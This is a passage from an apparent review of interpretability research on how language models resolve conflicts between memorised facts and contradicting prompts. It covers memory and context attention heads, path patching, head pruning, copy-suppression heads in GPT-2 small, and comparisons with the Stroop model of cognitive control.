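The chosen in-context head had a smaller effect in both directions. Strengthening it raised the share of contextual answers by about 12 percentage points, with little gain for frequent cities, and the frequency effects remained. The paper labels this head 19.14 in the scaling results, 19.12 in its list of selected heads and 19.4 in its analysis of weights, so only its layer, 19, is certain.

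### What the reversal changed

Roughly a third of the 60-point rise in contextual answers came from a drop in replies that named neither the contextual nor the memorised city, rather than from a drop in memorised answers. Before the intervention, 31% of the model's replies named neither city. Most of these just repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". Afterwards, only about 10% named neither.

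The replies also changed in form after the intervention. The number beginning with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, or 91% of the total. Of these 57,440 replies, 92% gave the contextual answer, so nearly all the contextual answers came from replies of this form. This opening repeats the words that precede "London" in the prompt, and an induction head copies the next token after such a repetition. Reversing head 15.7 may therefore have worked largely by changing how the reply began. Yu and colleagues proposed that this opening helps the model attend to the prompt and copy from it, but left this for later experiments. The repeated opening does not lead to copying in every model. When Fouilhé and colleagues ended the prompt with "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised answer 71% of the time.

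Yu and colleagues analysed the weights that determine head 15.7's output to see what kind of information it carries. A singular value decomposition splits these weights into directions ranked by strength, and the unembedding matrix shows which tokens each direction favours. One direction favours "Italian", "Italy" and "Naples", and another favours "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". Many others contain place names, though some contain only fragments of words. This suggests that the head supplies geographical information rather than representing a general preference for true statements. The in-context head used for comparison, labelled 19.4, showed no such pattern, but it may not be the in-context head used in the scaling experiments.

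A further test used CounterFact, a dataset with many kinds of facts. One prompt states that Google developed the Apple A5 chip and then asks, in different words, who created it. With the same heads and settings, contextual and memorised answers both became rarer, and more replies contained neither. Head 15.7 therefore apparently contributes to answers outside geography too, but reversing it no longer favours contextual answers over memorised ones.

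Scaling head 11.11 affected capitals in a similar way to scaling head 15.7, although the weights of head 11.11 favour no recognisable group of words. Other researchers later found heads that switch between the memory and in-context roles. Yu and colleagues compared the model's answers across the frequency groups, but not head 15.7's own contributions. The parallel with practice therefore lacks evidence on whether the head promotes the capitals of frequently mentioned countries more strongly.

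### Practice that changes what the model attends to

Training can also shift the balance between context and memory without teaching the model the facts in question. Developers usually follow the main training with *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B answered conflict prompts during this stage. In one run, Llama2-7B's share of contextual answers rose from 30% to 60% and then fell to about 35%, while its scores on standard tests kept improving.

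The fall in contextual answers seems to depend on training examples whose context adds little to what the model already knows. A passage about Lionel Messi's career, for instance, adds little if the question is which country he plays for and the model already knows. The fall almost disappeared when the researchers took the examples that came with a context and removed the quarter in which the model could best predict the response without it. Learning more facts and relying on them doesn't seem to explain the fall. When the researchers removed every example that mentioned a country or capital, about 5% of the data, contextual answers to conflict prompts about capitals still rose and fell. They also fell when the researchers kept only examples that came with a context.

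Goyal and colleagues explain this with a transformer that has one layer and one head. Its input is a context, a subject and a relation, such as "Bangkok", "Thailand" and "capital". The logits at the last position are

logits = p_c · v_c + p_s · v_s + p_r · v_r,

where the p's are the attention weights on the context, subject and relation, which add up to 1, and the v's are the logits that each token's content would contribute. Early in tuning, the model makes its largest errors on examples that require the context, so training increases p_c. Once those errors have shrunk, examples that the model can also answer from the subject have more influence, and training moves attention back to p_s.

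Suppose a conflict prompt gives "Chiang Mai" as the capital of Thailand. For illustration, ignore the relation and assume that, before attention weighting, the context adds 8 to the logit for "Chiang Mai" and the subject adds 8 to the logit for "Bangkok". With attention weights of 0.6 on the context and 0.4 on the subject, Chiang Mai leads by 1.6. Swapping the weights puts Bangkok ahead by 1.6 without changing the model's stored knowledge of Thailand. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell during tuning, but this was not shown to have caused the change in answers.

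Training after the main stage does not always cause the later fall. Fouilhé and colleagues compared finished models with their base versions on the capital task. Memorised answers were 41 percentage points more common in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models, but 14 points less common in the versions trained for reasoning and 10 points less common in Qwen3. These tests used plain text without a chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. That may matter, because *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of context awareness when the template is applied and links it to a learned bias between the two roles.

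In both the account of instruction tuning and the Stroop model, the outcome depends on attention as well as on the strength of stored knowledge. But practice in the Stroop model does not change the connections from the task demand units. Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall in reliance on context to training examples in which two sources give the same answer and the model can learn to rely on either. The Stroop model is never trained on such examples, because none of its training examples combines a word with a colour.

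## Where the two answers meet inside the network

In the Stroop model, colour and word first affect each other at the response units. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for where competing answers meet in a transformer. They used Yu and colleagues' capital-city task, but first asked each question without the false statement and kept only the countries whose capitals the model knew. Every conflict prompt therefore had a memorised answer that the model could produce.

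They analysed GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers with 25 heads each, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers with 16 heads each. The details below are for GPT-2 XL, and GPT-J showed similar trends.

### The route to the last token

The first experiment tested which components matter, and at which tokens. Jin and colleagues divided each prompt into six parts: the country, relation and city in the false statement, the country and relation in the question, and the last token. For each part, they set the output of either the MLPs or the attention heads to zero in about five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's original answer. Zeroing MLPs had a large effect in early layers and little or none in late ones. Attention mattered most at the last token, in the middle and late layers. Geva and colleagues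 had found much the same order, early MLPs followed by later attention, on prompts without a conflict.

The second experiment used Geva and colleagues' method to test whether the top prediction from a layer's output at the last token matched the model's final answer. Attention outputs matched it far more often than MLP outputs did, mainly in layers 24 to 48.

The third experiment traced where this information came from. The researchers blocked attention from the last token to one part of the prompt, in about nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation in the question ("capital") made the answer less probable when they did it in the early to middle layers. Blocking attention to the country in the question had the same effect in somewhat later layers.

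When the model had answered "Warsaw", blocking "London" in the middle to late layers made Warsaw more probable, but blocking "Poland" in the same false statement made it less probable. The false statement can therefore contribute to both answers, because the last token gets the contextual answer from the city and the memorised one from the country's name. Some stored knowledge also comes from the country named in the question.

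Jin and colleagues describe the process in three stages. Early MLPs add related information to the tokens for the country and the city, attention passes the question to the last token, and later attention layers extract the competing answers at that token.

They then looked for the heads responsible for the third stage. To estimate how much the loss for each answer depends on a head, they multiplied the head's output by the gradient of that loss. The difference between the two scores shows which answer the head affects more. They labelled the top 5% of heads for the memorised answer "memory heads" and the top 5% for the contextual answer "context heads", or 60 of each among GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads. When they applied the unembedding matrix to these heads' outputs, memory heads mostly produced the memorised answer and context heads the contextual one. This check is useful because it doesn't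 rely on the gradients used to select the heads.

### Path patching and pruning

The gradient score for one head also reflects the influence of others. Ordinary activation patching has a similar problem. As *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains, a patched head may affect the logits directly or by changing what a later component does. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of GPT-2 small, separates these effects by holding the other heads fixed. To score a head's support for the contextual answer, Jin and colleagues followed three steps:

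1. Run the conflict prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Replace "London" with a placeholder for an unknown word, run the prompt again and save the outputs.
3. Run the original prompt with one head's output from step 2 and all the others from step 1.

The score is the drop in London's lead over Warsaw between the first run and the third. Suppose London has a probability of 0.60 and Warsaw 0.30 in the first run, and 0.45 and 0.43 in the third. London's lead falls from 0.30 to 0.02, so the head's score is 0.28. A negative score means London's lead grows when the head no longer receives information about London. For the memorised answer, the researchers instead replaced "Poland" in both sentences and measured Warsaw's lead over London.

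In this procedure, Wang and colleagues held only the heads fixed and let the model recalculate its MLPs, so a head's score includes its effects through later MLPs. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the technique to any set of paths through a network. They stressed that the technique shows which parts matter on a particular dataset, but not what those parts compute or whether they matter on other datasets.

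Jin and colleagues used the scores in an intervention called PH3 (Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing). PH3 zeroes the heads with the most negative scores for the contextual answer to increase the use of context, or those with the most negative scores for the memorised answer to increase the use of memory. Removing about 5% of the heads usually worked well and required no retraining. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer on conflict prompts about capitals.

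| Model | Memorised, before | Memorised, after pruning for memory | Contextual, before | Contextual, after pruning for context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
| OPT-1.3B | 40.5 | 95.0 | 59.5 | 97.0 |
| OPT-2.7B | 40.2 | 93.4 | 59.8 | 97.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 53.3 | 90.2 | 46.6 | 81.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 59.7 | 95.0 | 40.3 | 76.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |
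| Llama-2-13B | 60.6 | 86.3 | 39.4 | 92.1 |
| **Average** | **49.7** | **93.7** | **50.3** | **88.8** |

Pruning raised the share of memorised answers above the 50% that Yu and colleagues had reached in Pythia-1.4b by strengthening a memory head. Pruning adds no knowledge, so the memorised answer must already have been available to the model for most of these prompts but lost to the contextual one. This resembles the Stroop model, in which the losing answer still receives input from its own pathway.

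Pruning for context, however, may remove heads that work against copying as well as heads that retrieve facts. A head that recalls Warsaw from "Poland" and ignores "London" would score close to zero on the context test, since replacing "London" would hardly change its output. A head would score strongly negative only if its output changed with "London" in a way that reduced London's lead.

Jin and colleagues also tested the heads they had found on capitals with other kinds of facts. In Llama-2-7B, pruning to favour memory raised the share of memorised answers about a country's continent from 30.9% to 90.5%. But in OPT-1.3B, pruning to favour context lowered the share of contextual answers about continents from 80.8% to 44.1%. Memorised answers also fell, to 1.6%, so more than half the replies gave neither answer. The researchers concluded that PH3 finds universal memory and context heads,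 but the OPT-1.3B result suggests that some of these heads have other functions. They acknowledged this possibility and had not tested how pruning affects a model's general abilities.

The gains were smaller when the models answered ordinary questions from five retrieved passages. Pruning raised recall (whether the reply contains the correct answer) by an average of 4.8 percentage points across three models. Adding an instruction to the prompt increased the gain to 6.2 points.

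In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested PH3 alongside five other methods. Pruning heads to favour the context gave nearly perfect results on simple synthetic conflicts, but so did a carefully chosen prompt. Neither method brought a comparable gain on more realistic material, such as Wikipedia passages and evidence for fact-checking. Pruning for context also made models worse at giving the memorised answer when the context was irrelevant. Either the pruned heads help with recall, or the models copied from the irrelevant text once those heads were removed. PH3 later served as a baseline for JuICE, another method that intervenes on attention heads.

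### When the prompt contains both answers

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL prompts that stated both answers, such as "The capital of Poland is Warsaw. The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. The model gave the memorised answer 97.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% when the prompt contained only the false statement. Blocking attention suggested that, at the last token, the model was now copying Warsaw from the prompt instead of recalling it from the country's name.

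Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, found a similar change without any conflict between the contextual and memorised answers. They gave Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) factual questions with a passage that contained the right answer once. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject of the question reduced the answer's probability by less than 5%. Blocking attention to the answer in the passage reduced it by 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. They also found, on only 50 prompts, that the MLPs at the subject had much less influence when the passage was present. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reported a similar reduction in the MLPs' influence on more than 1,200 prompts.

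These results are hard to reconcile with fixed, independent pathways. In Stroop terms, the two-answer prompt is like a patch of red ink shown with the words RED and GREEN. The colour pathway's contribution would depend on the ink and on attention, but not on which words appeared. GPT-2 XL, however, seemed to stop recalling Warsaw from memory when "Warsaw" appeared in the prompt. If so, the content of one source determines whether the model uses the other, and an answer that matches what the model would say without any context may not come from memory.

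But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Jin and colleagues measured changes in probability. Suppose that recall adds 3 to the logit for "Warsaw" and copying adds 2 to the logit for "London". Warsaw leads by 1 and, ignoring other tokens, has a probability of 73%. Blocking recall cuts this to 12%. If the prompt also says "Warsaw" and copying it adds another 5, Warsaw's probability rises to 99.8%, and blocking recall cuts it only to 95%. Recall adds 3 to the logit in both cases, but blocking it changes the probability much less in the second. Measuring the heads' contributions to the logits on both kinds of prompt would show whether recall had stopped.

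Wadhwa and colleagues' result has the same problem, because they also blocked only the subject in the question. If the passage named the subject too, the model could have recalled the fact from that mention, as GPT-2 XL did from the country's name in the false statement.

Jin and colleagues inferred from the two-answer prompts that attention can distinguish internal from external knowledge and select between them. The 97.6% figure doesn't require such a mechanism. Both memory and the prompt supported Warsaw, while only the prompt supported London, so simply adding the contributions would favour Warsaw.

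The order of the sentences may also have mattered. The true statement always came first, and Jin and colleagues did not report a test with the order reversed. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that seven models relied too heavily on the first of several conflicting passages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the residual stream at the last token leaned towards the first passage in every layer.

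Position also matters in the capital-city task. Fouilhé and colleagues added 128 tokens of unrelated text to conflict prompts for Pythia-2.8B. The model preferred the contextual answer 92.5% of the time when this text came between the false statement and the question, but 40.7% of the time when it came before both. In Jin and colleagues' two-answer prompts, the false statement came immediately before the question, which may have put London at a disadvantage. But GPT-2 XL may not share this pattern, since unrelated text between the false statement and the question made many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models less likely to give the contextual answer.

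### The last token and the response units

The last token's residual stream resembles the Stroop model's response units in that contributions to both answers add up there. This is true of any transformer, whether or not it has separate pathways. Jin and colleagues found that both answers arrive mainly through attention, mostly in the second half of GPT-2 XL's layers.

Later work suggests that other models share the timing seen in GPT-2 XL. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token in 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 500 capital-city prompts for each condition. In every model family, a clear gap between the contextual and memorised answers appeared only in the second half of the network. An answer may be present in a form the lens cannot detect, so this result shows when the preference becomes readable rather than when the conflict begins.

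In the Stroop model, the response units pass their activation only to the running totals of evidence. In GPT-2 XL, however, the answers accumulate in the last token's residual stream over about 24 layers, and each of these layers receives the total so far. If a head in layer 30 adds information about London, a head in layer 40 can respond to it by strengthening London, weakening it or retrieving something else.

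The answers also compete differently in the two models. In the Stroop model, input that excites the "red" unit also inhibits the "green" one. In the transformer's residual stream, a contribution that raises the logit for "London" need not lower the logit for "Warsaw", so both logits can rise together. Competition is unavoidable only at the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

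The answers may also meet before the last token. Jin and colleagues blocked attention only from the last token, but "Poland" in the question comes after "London" in the false statement, so its vector may already contain information about London. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) used activation patching on prompts containing computer code and found that information about a conflict mattered first at the changed tokens, then at a few intermediate tokens, and finally at the last token. Half of the 720 runs had at most one intermediate token. Meeting before the last token would contradict the 1990 model but not Cohen and colleagues' wider framework.

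It is unclear how much late MLPs change the mixture. Lv and colleagues found a deep MLP that maps a country to its capital, while Jin and colleagues found that zeroing late MLPs hardly affected GPT-2 XL's answers. The two studies used different prompts and methods, and a model may compensate for losing only a few layers' MLPs. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of conflicts between two memorised facts, intervened only on attention heads and acknowledged that a fuller account would have to include MLPs.

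## Attention heads that lower the copied answer

Jin and colleagues pruned attention heads to make models rely more on context. Some of those heads may recall no facts and only work against copying. In 2024, Ortu and colleagues described two such heads in GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). They used CounterFact to build 10,000 conflict prompts, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Here the contextual answer is Google and the memorised answer is Apple, each a single token. They used a second set of 10,000 prompts for Pythia-6.9B.

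GPT-2 small ranked the contextual answer above the memorised one in 96% of its prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%. (One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes the memorised answer as dominant in the 96%.) In GPT-2 small, the logits of both answers at the last token rose through the layers from below 1 to about 15, and the contextual answer's logit became the higher of the two after the fifth layer. Attention contributed more to this difference than the MLPs did.

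### Opposing one answer without supporting the other

Ortu and colleagues used head attribution to find the heads that widened or narrowed the contextual answer's lead over the memorised one. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 were among those that widened it most. (L9H6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0, so the last of GPT-2 small's 12 layers is layer 11.) L10H7 and L11H10 narrowed it most, accounting for 33% and 37% of the network's total contribution against the contextual answer.

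These two heads attended mainly to "Google", as the copying heads do, whereas a head that recalls who developed the iPhone should draw on the word "iPhone". On average they lowered the logit of the contextual answer, "Google", by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network. Their contribution to the memorised answer, "Apple", was below the average for their layers, so they had seemed to promote it only because they lowered the logit of "Google".

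Head attribution can hide this distinction because it subtracts one answer's logit from the other's. Two hypothetical heads for the Poland prompt show the problem.

| Head | London | Warsaw | London minus Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls Warsaw | 0.0 | +4.0 | −4.0 |
| Suppresses London | −4.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |

The two heads have the same score, but they can lead to different answers. Suppose the rest of the model gives London a logit of 10, Kraków 8 and Warsaw 7. The first head raises Warsaw to 11, so the model answers "Warsaw". The second lowers London to 6, so the model answers "Kraków". A suppressing head produces the memorised answer only if that answer is already in second place.

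Removing both heads cut GPT-2 small's memorised answers from 4.13% to 0.65% of the 10,000 prompts. Most of the memorised answers therefore depended on these heads, but the heads changed the outcome in only about 350 prompts. In the rest, the model usually gave the contextual answer with or without them.

### How copy suppression works

L10H7 was already known when Ortu and colleagues found it in their conflict prompts. Wang and colleagues had noticed in 2022 that it worked against the correct name in sentences about Mary and John. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, investigated what the head does in other kinds of text. They studied it on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages that imitates GPT-2's training text, and described its main function in three steps:

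1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head's output lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, including "war", more probable.

In another example, the text mentions cocaine and continues with "cocaine and alcohol". After "and", the earlier layers predict "cocaine" again, and L10H7 lowers that prediction. The head does not have to supply "alcohol", because softmax redistributes the probability that "cocaine" loses.

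The second step depends on the match between a prediction and a word in the text. A head computes its attention from a *query*, a vector derived from the current position, and a *key* derived from each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. McDougall and colleagues gave L10H7 artificial queries, each representing the prediction of a single token, and compared them with the keys for every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the predicted token's own key. The match was much weaker when the query represented a word in the text rather than a prediction, so the head does more than look for repeated words.

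For the third step, they calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended to only one token. In 84.70% of cases, that token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. The exceptions were mostly function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78.24% for tokens that received at least 10% of the head's attention. The head also suppresses close variants of the token it attends to. For example, attention to "prisons" can lower the logit for "prison" more than the logit for "prisons".

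To estimate how much of L10H7's behaviour these steps explain, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at the current position, and only the part that lowered those same tokens. They then measured how far the model's probabilities moved from their original values, using a standard measure called KL divergence, and compared this with the change when they replaced the head's whole direct contribution to the logits with its average:

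share explained = 1 − (divergence with copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the head averaged out).

The result was 76.9% when measured by KL divergence, but 45% when measured by the absolute change in prediction error. Similar restrictions also preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although L10H7 had the highest score. The account also does not predict exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly. When the researchers recalculated its attention using only the prediction of each token in the text, they recovered 25% of its effect, or 61% after allowing for related words and making other adjustments. The head is also influenced by something else in the residual stream that they could not identify.

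The three steps fit the iPhone prompt well. The heads in layers 7 and 9 raise "Google" before L10H7 acts. L9H6 and L9H9 account for 65% of what layer 9 adds to the contextual answer's lead. McDougall and colleagues found that the same two heads direct L10H7's attention in the sentences about Mary and John. In the iPhone prompt, they probably copy "Google" and so cause L10H7 to suppress it, though Ortu and colleagues did not test this link.

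L11H10 also suppresses copied tokens. If L10H7 has already lowered the logit for "Google", L11H10 has less to suppress. If a researcher removes L10H7, L11H10 can partly compensate. Removing only one head would therefore understate their joint effect.

### Why a model would suppress copying

A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so copying earlier words often helps a model predict the next one. But in a phrase like "love and war", copying would wrongly predict a second "love" after "and". McDougall and colleagues suggested that suppression heads may form to correct such errors. The head mostly does not suppress function words such as "of", which weakly supports this idea, because seeing "of" once does not make another "of" more likely.

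They also considered a more general explanation, that the head limits overconfidence. Raising a prediction from very probable to almost certain gains a model little if the prediction is correct, but loses it a great deal if the prediction is wrong.

Measurements of each head's direct effect give this explanation some support, although one sentence in the paper suggests the opposite. L10H7 reduced overconfidence, while most other heads increased it. L10H7 does this by lowering the logits of particular tokens, whereas entropy neurons adjust the model's confidence across the whole vocabulary.

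Neither explanation requires the head to distinguish true statements from false ones. On OpenWebText, L10H7 improved predictions on average, but it made them worse almost as often as it made them better. McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters) and weaker signs in Pythia models.

### Strengthening the two heads

Ortu and colleagues tried to increase the share of memorised answers by strengthening the heads' attention to the contextual answer. In GPT-2 small, they multiplied the attention weight from the last token to "Google" by 5 in L10H7 and L11H10. The share of memorised answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 raised the share from 30% to about 50%. This changed only two of GPT-2 small's 33,264 attention values and three of Pythia-6.9B's 270,848.

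The result shows how strongly these heads can affect the answer, but not how strongly they normally do. The change would raise an attention weight of 0.4 on "Google" to 2.0, which is impossible in the unmodified model because a head's weights add up to 1. The researchers also chose which position to strengthen, knowing which answer was false.

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads suppress only false statements. They replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Correct answers became steadily rarer as the researchers strengthened the heads, which should have done little harm if the heads suppressed only false statements. In GPT-2 small, the share of correct answers fell below 90% with a multiplier of 5 and below 70% with a multiplier of 10.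 In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell below 70% with a multiplier of 10, and the wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

These heads therefore suppress both true and false copied answers. The multipliers are artificial here too, but McDougall and colleagues found the same behaviour in L10H7 at its normal strength on ordinary text. As a control, Campregher and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small. With multipliers up to 10, the model mostly kept giving the contextual answer.

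### Where the memorised answers came from

If the heads only lower "Google", the answer that replaces it must come from somewhere else. In many of these prompts, it may come from the prompt itself. Campregher and colleagues found that the subject's name contains the true answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts. In the other prompts, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time, and 45% of the time it gave neither the true answer nor the contextual one.

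By these figures, about 84% of the true answers after the intervention came from prompts whose subject contained the answer. Some of these may still be recalled facts, since a model can memorise that Microsoft developed Office. But the model could also have copied them from the subject once the intervention made "Google" less likely. The rise from 4% to 50% is therefore poor evidence that GPT-2 small was recalling facts.

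The Pythia-6.9B results are better evidence of recall. Only 28.6% of the prompts contain the answer in the subject. In the remaining prompts, the intervention raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40%, a modest gain that copying from the subject cannot explain.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports another problem with the prompts. Ortu and colleagues had intended to include only facts that each model completed correctly without the false statement. But the true answer was the model's top prediction for 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia-6.9B prompts and only 5,179, just over half, of the GPT-2 prompts. After correcting this, Dotsinski and colleagues still found the same specialised heads in both models, and these heads worked mainly by lowering the contextual answer.

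The dataset's subject matter also affects the result. Cars and computers account for more than half of the GPT-2 prompts, and these prompts mostly ask which company made a product named after it. When Dotsinski and colleagues divided the prompts into topics, strengthening the two heads made the memorised answer win more often than the contextual one only for cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. The effect was even weaker on facts from another dataset, MQuAKE, but only 228 of those prompts passed the filters.

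### Changes in wording and model

The intervention also worked with other openings, though not equally well. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words and used a multiplier of 5 on GPT-2 small. The table shows memorised answers as a percentage of all memorised and contextual answers.

| Opening | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 5.0 | 46.2 |
| Validate | 6.3 | 50.2 |
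| Assess | 6.4 | 49.1 |
| Verify | 4.3 | 42.7 |
| Fact Check | 3.4 | 32.1 |
| Review | 1.9 | 30.8 |

Changing the second sentence to a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", had a much larger effect, raising memorised answers to 49.8% before any intervention. This suggests that GPT-2 small had mainly been continuing a repeated sentence rather than following an instruction to redefine something. Questions do not have the same effect in every model. In Fouilhé and colleagues' capital-city task, the question format favoured the contextual answer in Qwen3-14B.

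Strengthening the two heads on these questions raised the share of memorised answers to 94%, but this figure excludes replies that gave neither answer. Contextual answers fell from 2,171 to 175, while memorised answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. About 1,400 of the 4,329 prompts now produced some other token. Most of the lost contextual answers were not replaced by memorised ones, which would be expected if the heads suppress one answer without supplying another.

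Campregher and colleagues varied the statements to separate the effect of repetition from that of the question format. One version of the first statement was "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." When the prompt ended with "iPhone was developed by", GPT-2 small gave the memorised answer 21.9% of the time without intervention and 76.5% with a multiplier of 5. When the second statement repeated the "Consider" form, these rates fell to 0.5% and 29.0%. Exact repetition strengthens copying, so the same extra suppression has less effect.

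Dotsinski and colleagues also looked for specialised heads in Llama 3.1 8B. One head, L27H20, strongly favoured the contextual answer, but support for the memorised answer was spread over many heads. Switching off L27H20, or multiplying the relevant attention weights of the two strongest opposing heads by 5, raised the share of memorised answers only from 15% to 22%.

Llama 3.1 8B may therefore spread suppression over more heads, or head attribution may have missed the important ones. The logit lens showed almost no preference in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final logit appeared only in the last layer. The researchers could not explain this jump and suspected that their method missed part of the process. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia-6.9B is almost as large and has heads that respond to the intervention.

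The effect of some heads in Pythia-6.9B also depends on the type of answer. Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 favours the contextual answer when the answers are places and the memorised answer when they are languages. Its average contribution over all prompts was only 0.03, which makes it look irrelevant.

### Two kinds of inhibition

The Stroop model also lowers the scores of competing answers, but in that model each pathway does so as part of supporting its own answer. A pathway for Warsaw would lower London's score because it supports Warsaw.

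L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of "London" because earlier layers have predicted it and it appears in the prompt, not because these heads promote a competing answer. The table compares this mechanism with the 1990 model and with the arrangement its authors later preferred, in which response units inhibit one another.

| Source of inhibition | What makes London's score fall | Direct effect on Warsaw |
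|---|---|---|
| Pathway in the 1990 model | Input that supports Warsaw | Raises it |
| Competition between response units | Activation of the Warsaw unit | None |
| Copy suppression | A prediction of London, with London in the prompt | None |

In both Stroop arrangements, the inhibition of London depends on support for Warsaw, but copy suppression does not need a competing answer. McDougall and colleagues tested L10H7 on repeated sequences of random tokens, for which a model has no memorised continuation. The head still suppressed the token that an induction head would copy, and more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small.

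L10H7 lowers an answer's logit more when earlier layers have raised it more. Suppose that earlier layers raise London's logit to 6, and that L10H7 then gives "London" an attention weight of 0.5 and lowers its logit by 2. If the earlier layers had raised the logit only to 2, the head might give "London" a weight of 0.1 and lower its logit by 0.4. The head would then reduce the difference between the two cases from 4 to 2.4. In the 1990 model, by contrast, a stronger pathway for London inhibits Warsaw more but does not increase the inhibition of London.

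The two accounts differ most clearly when the answer in the prompt matches the memorised one. In the Stroop model, a matching word only helps colour naming. In a transformer, if the prompt gives the true capital, memory and copying both support Warsaw, but the suppression heads can lower it. Campregher and colleagues' test with true statements shows this effect at artificial strengths. Repeating a memorised answer in the prompt may therefore help less than the combined effects of memory and copying would suggest, though no one has measured how large this loss is at normal strength in these prompts.

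These heads differ from the Stroop model's task demand units, although both influence the outcome without carrying an answer of their own. A task demand unit acts on the intermediate units, before the answer reaches the response stage, and affects "red" and "green" equally. L10H7 acts after copying has raised a particular answer at the last token, and lowers that answer more than others. Cohen and colleagues left open whether attention excites the relevant pathway, inhibits the irrelevant one, or does both. An inhibitory version could weaken copying as a whole, much as these heads do, but it would not target the answer that had been copied. To reproduce L10H7's effect, the Stroop model would need a connection through which a response unit inhibits itself. The 1990 version has no backward connections, and a transformer doesn't need them because later heads can respond to what earlier ones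 have added.

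## Attention heads that serve both answers

The labels "memory head" and "context head" imply that a head favours the same kind of answer across prompts. Li, Chen and Tong tested this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) by varying how strongly the prompt supports the false answer. Some influential heads favoured the memorised answer on one kind of prompt and the contextual answer on another. If one head handles both answers, the transformer lacks the separate pathways of the 1990 Stroop model.

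### Three kinds of prompt

Li and colleagues collected facts from six domains: countries' capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' founders and companies' headquarters. Each domain has roughly 200 or 500 facts, and each fact appears in three kinds of prompt:

- A *clean prompt* contains no false statement, as in "The name of the capital city of France is".
- A *one-sentence conflict* first states that the capital is Beijing, like the conflict prompts in most earlier work.
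- A *paragraph conflict* adds two sentences that present Beijing as the heart of France, and then asks for the capital.

The six models tested have 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the six domains, they gave the true answer to 60% to 83% of clean prompts, but to only 11% to 32% of prompts with a one-sentence conflict and fewer than 2% of those with a paragraph conflict.

The paragraph differs from the single sentence in being longer, naming Beijing three times, and ending with a question. Fouilhé and colleagues used the same prompts on 31 other models, and the paragraph raised the share of contextual answers in every one, by 1 to 57 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length had a comparable effect in the larger Pythia models, though not consistently in other families, so length may account for part of the paragraph's effect. Neither group ran this control on Gemma-2b,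 the model in which Li and colleagues looked for changes of role.

### Removing parts of Gemma-2b

Li and colleagues tested Gemma-2b, which has 26 layers in their study, only on capitals that it knew. They set the output of one layer's attention, MLP or both to zero and measured the change in the memorised answer's probability. Removing almost any component lowered this probability on clean prompts and raised it on paragraph conflicts, while the results on one-sentence conflicts were mixed. Only 1 of the 26 MLPs, 6 of the 26 attention modules and none of the whole layers raised the probability on all three kinds of prompt when removed.

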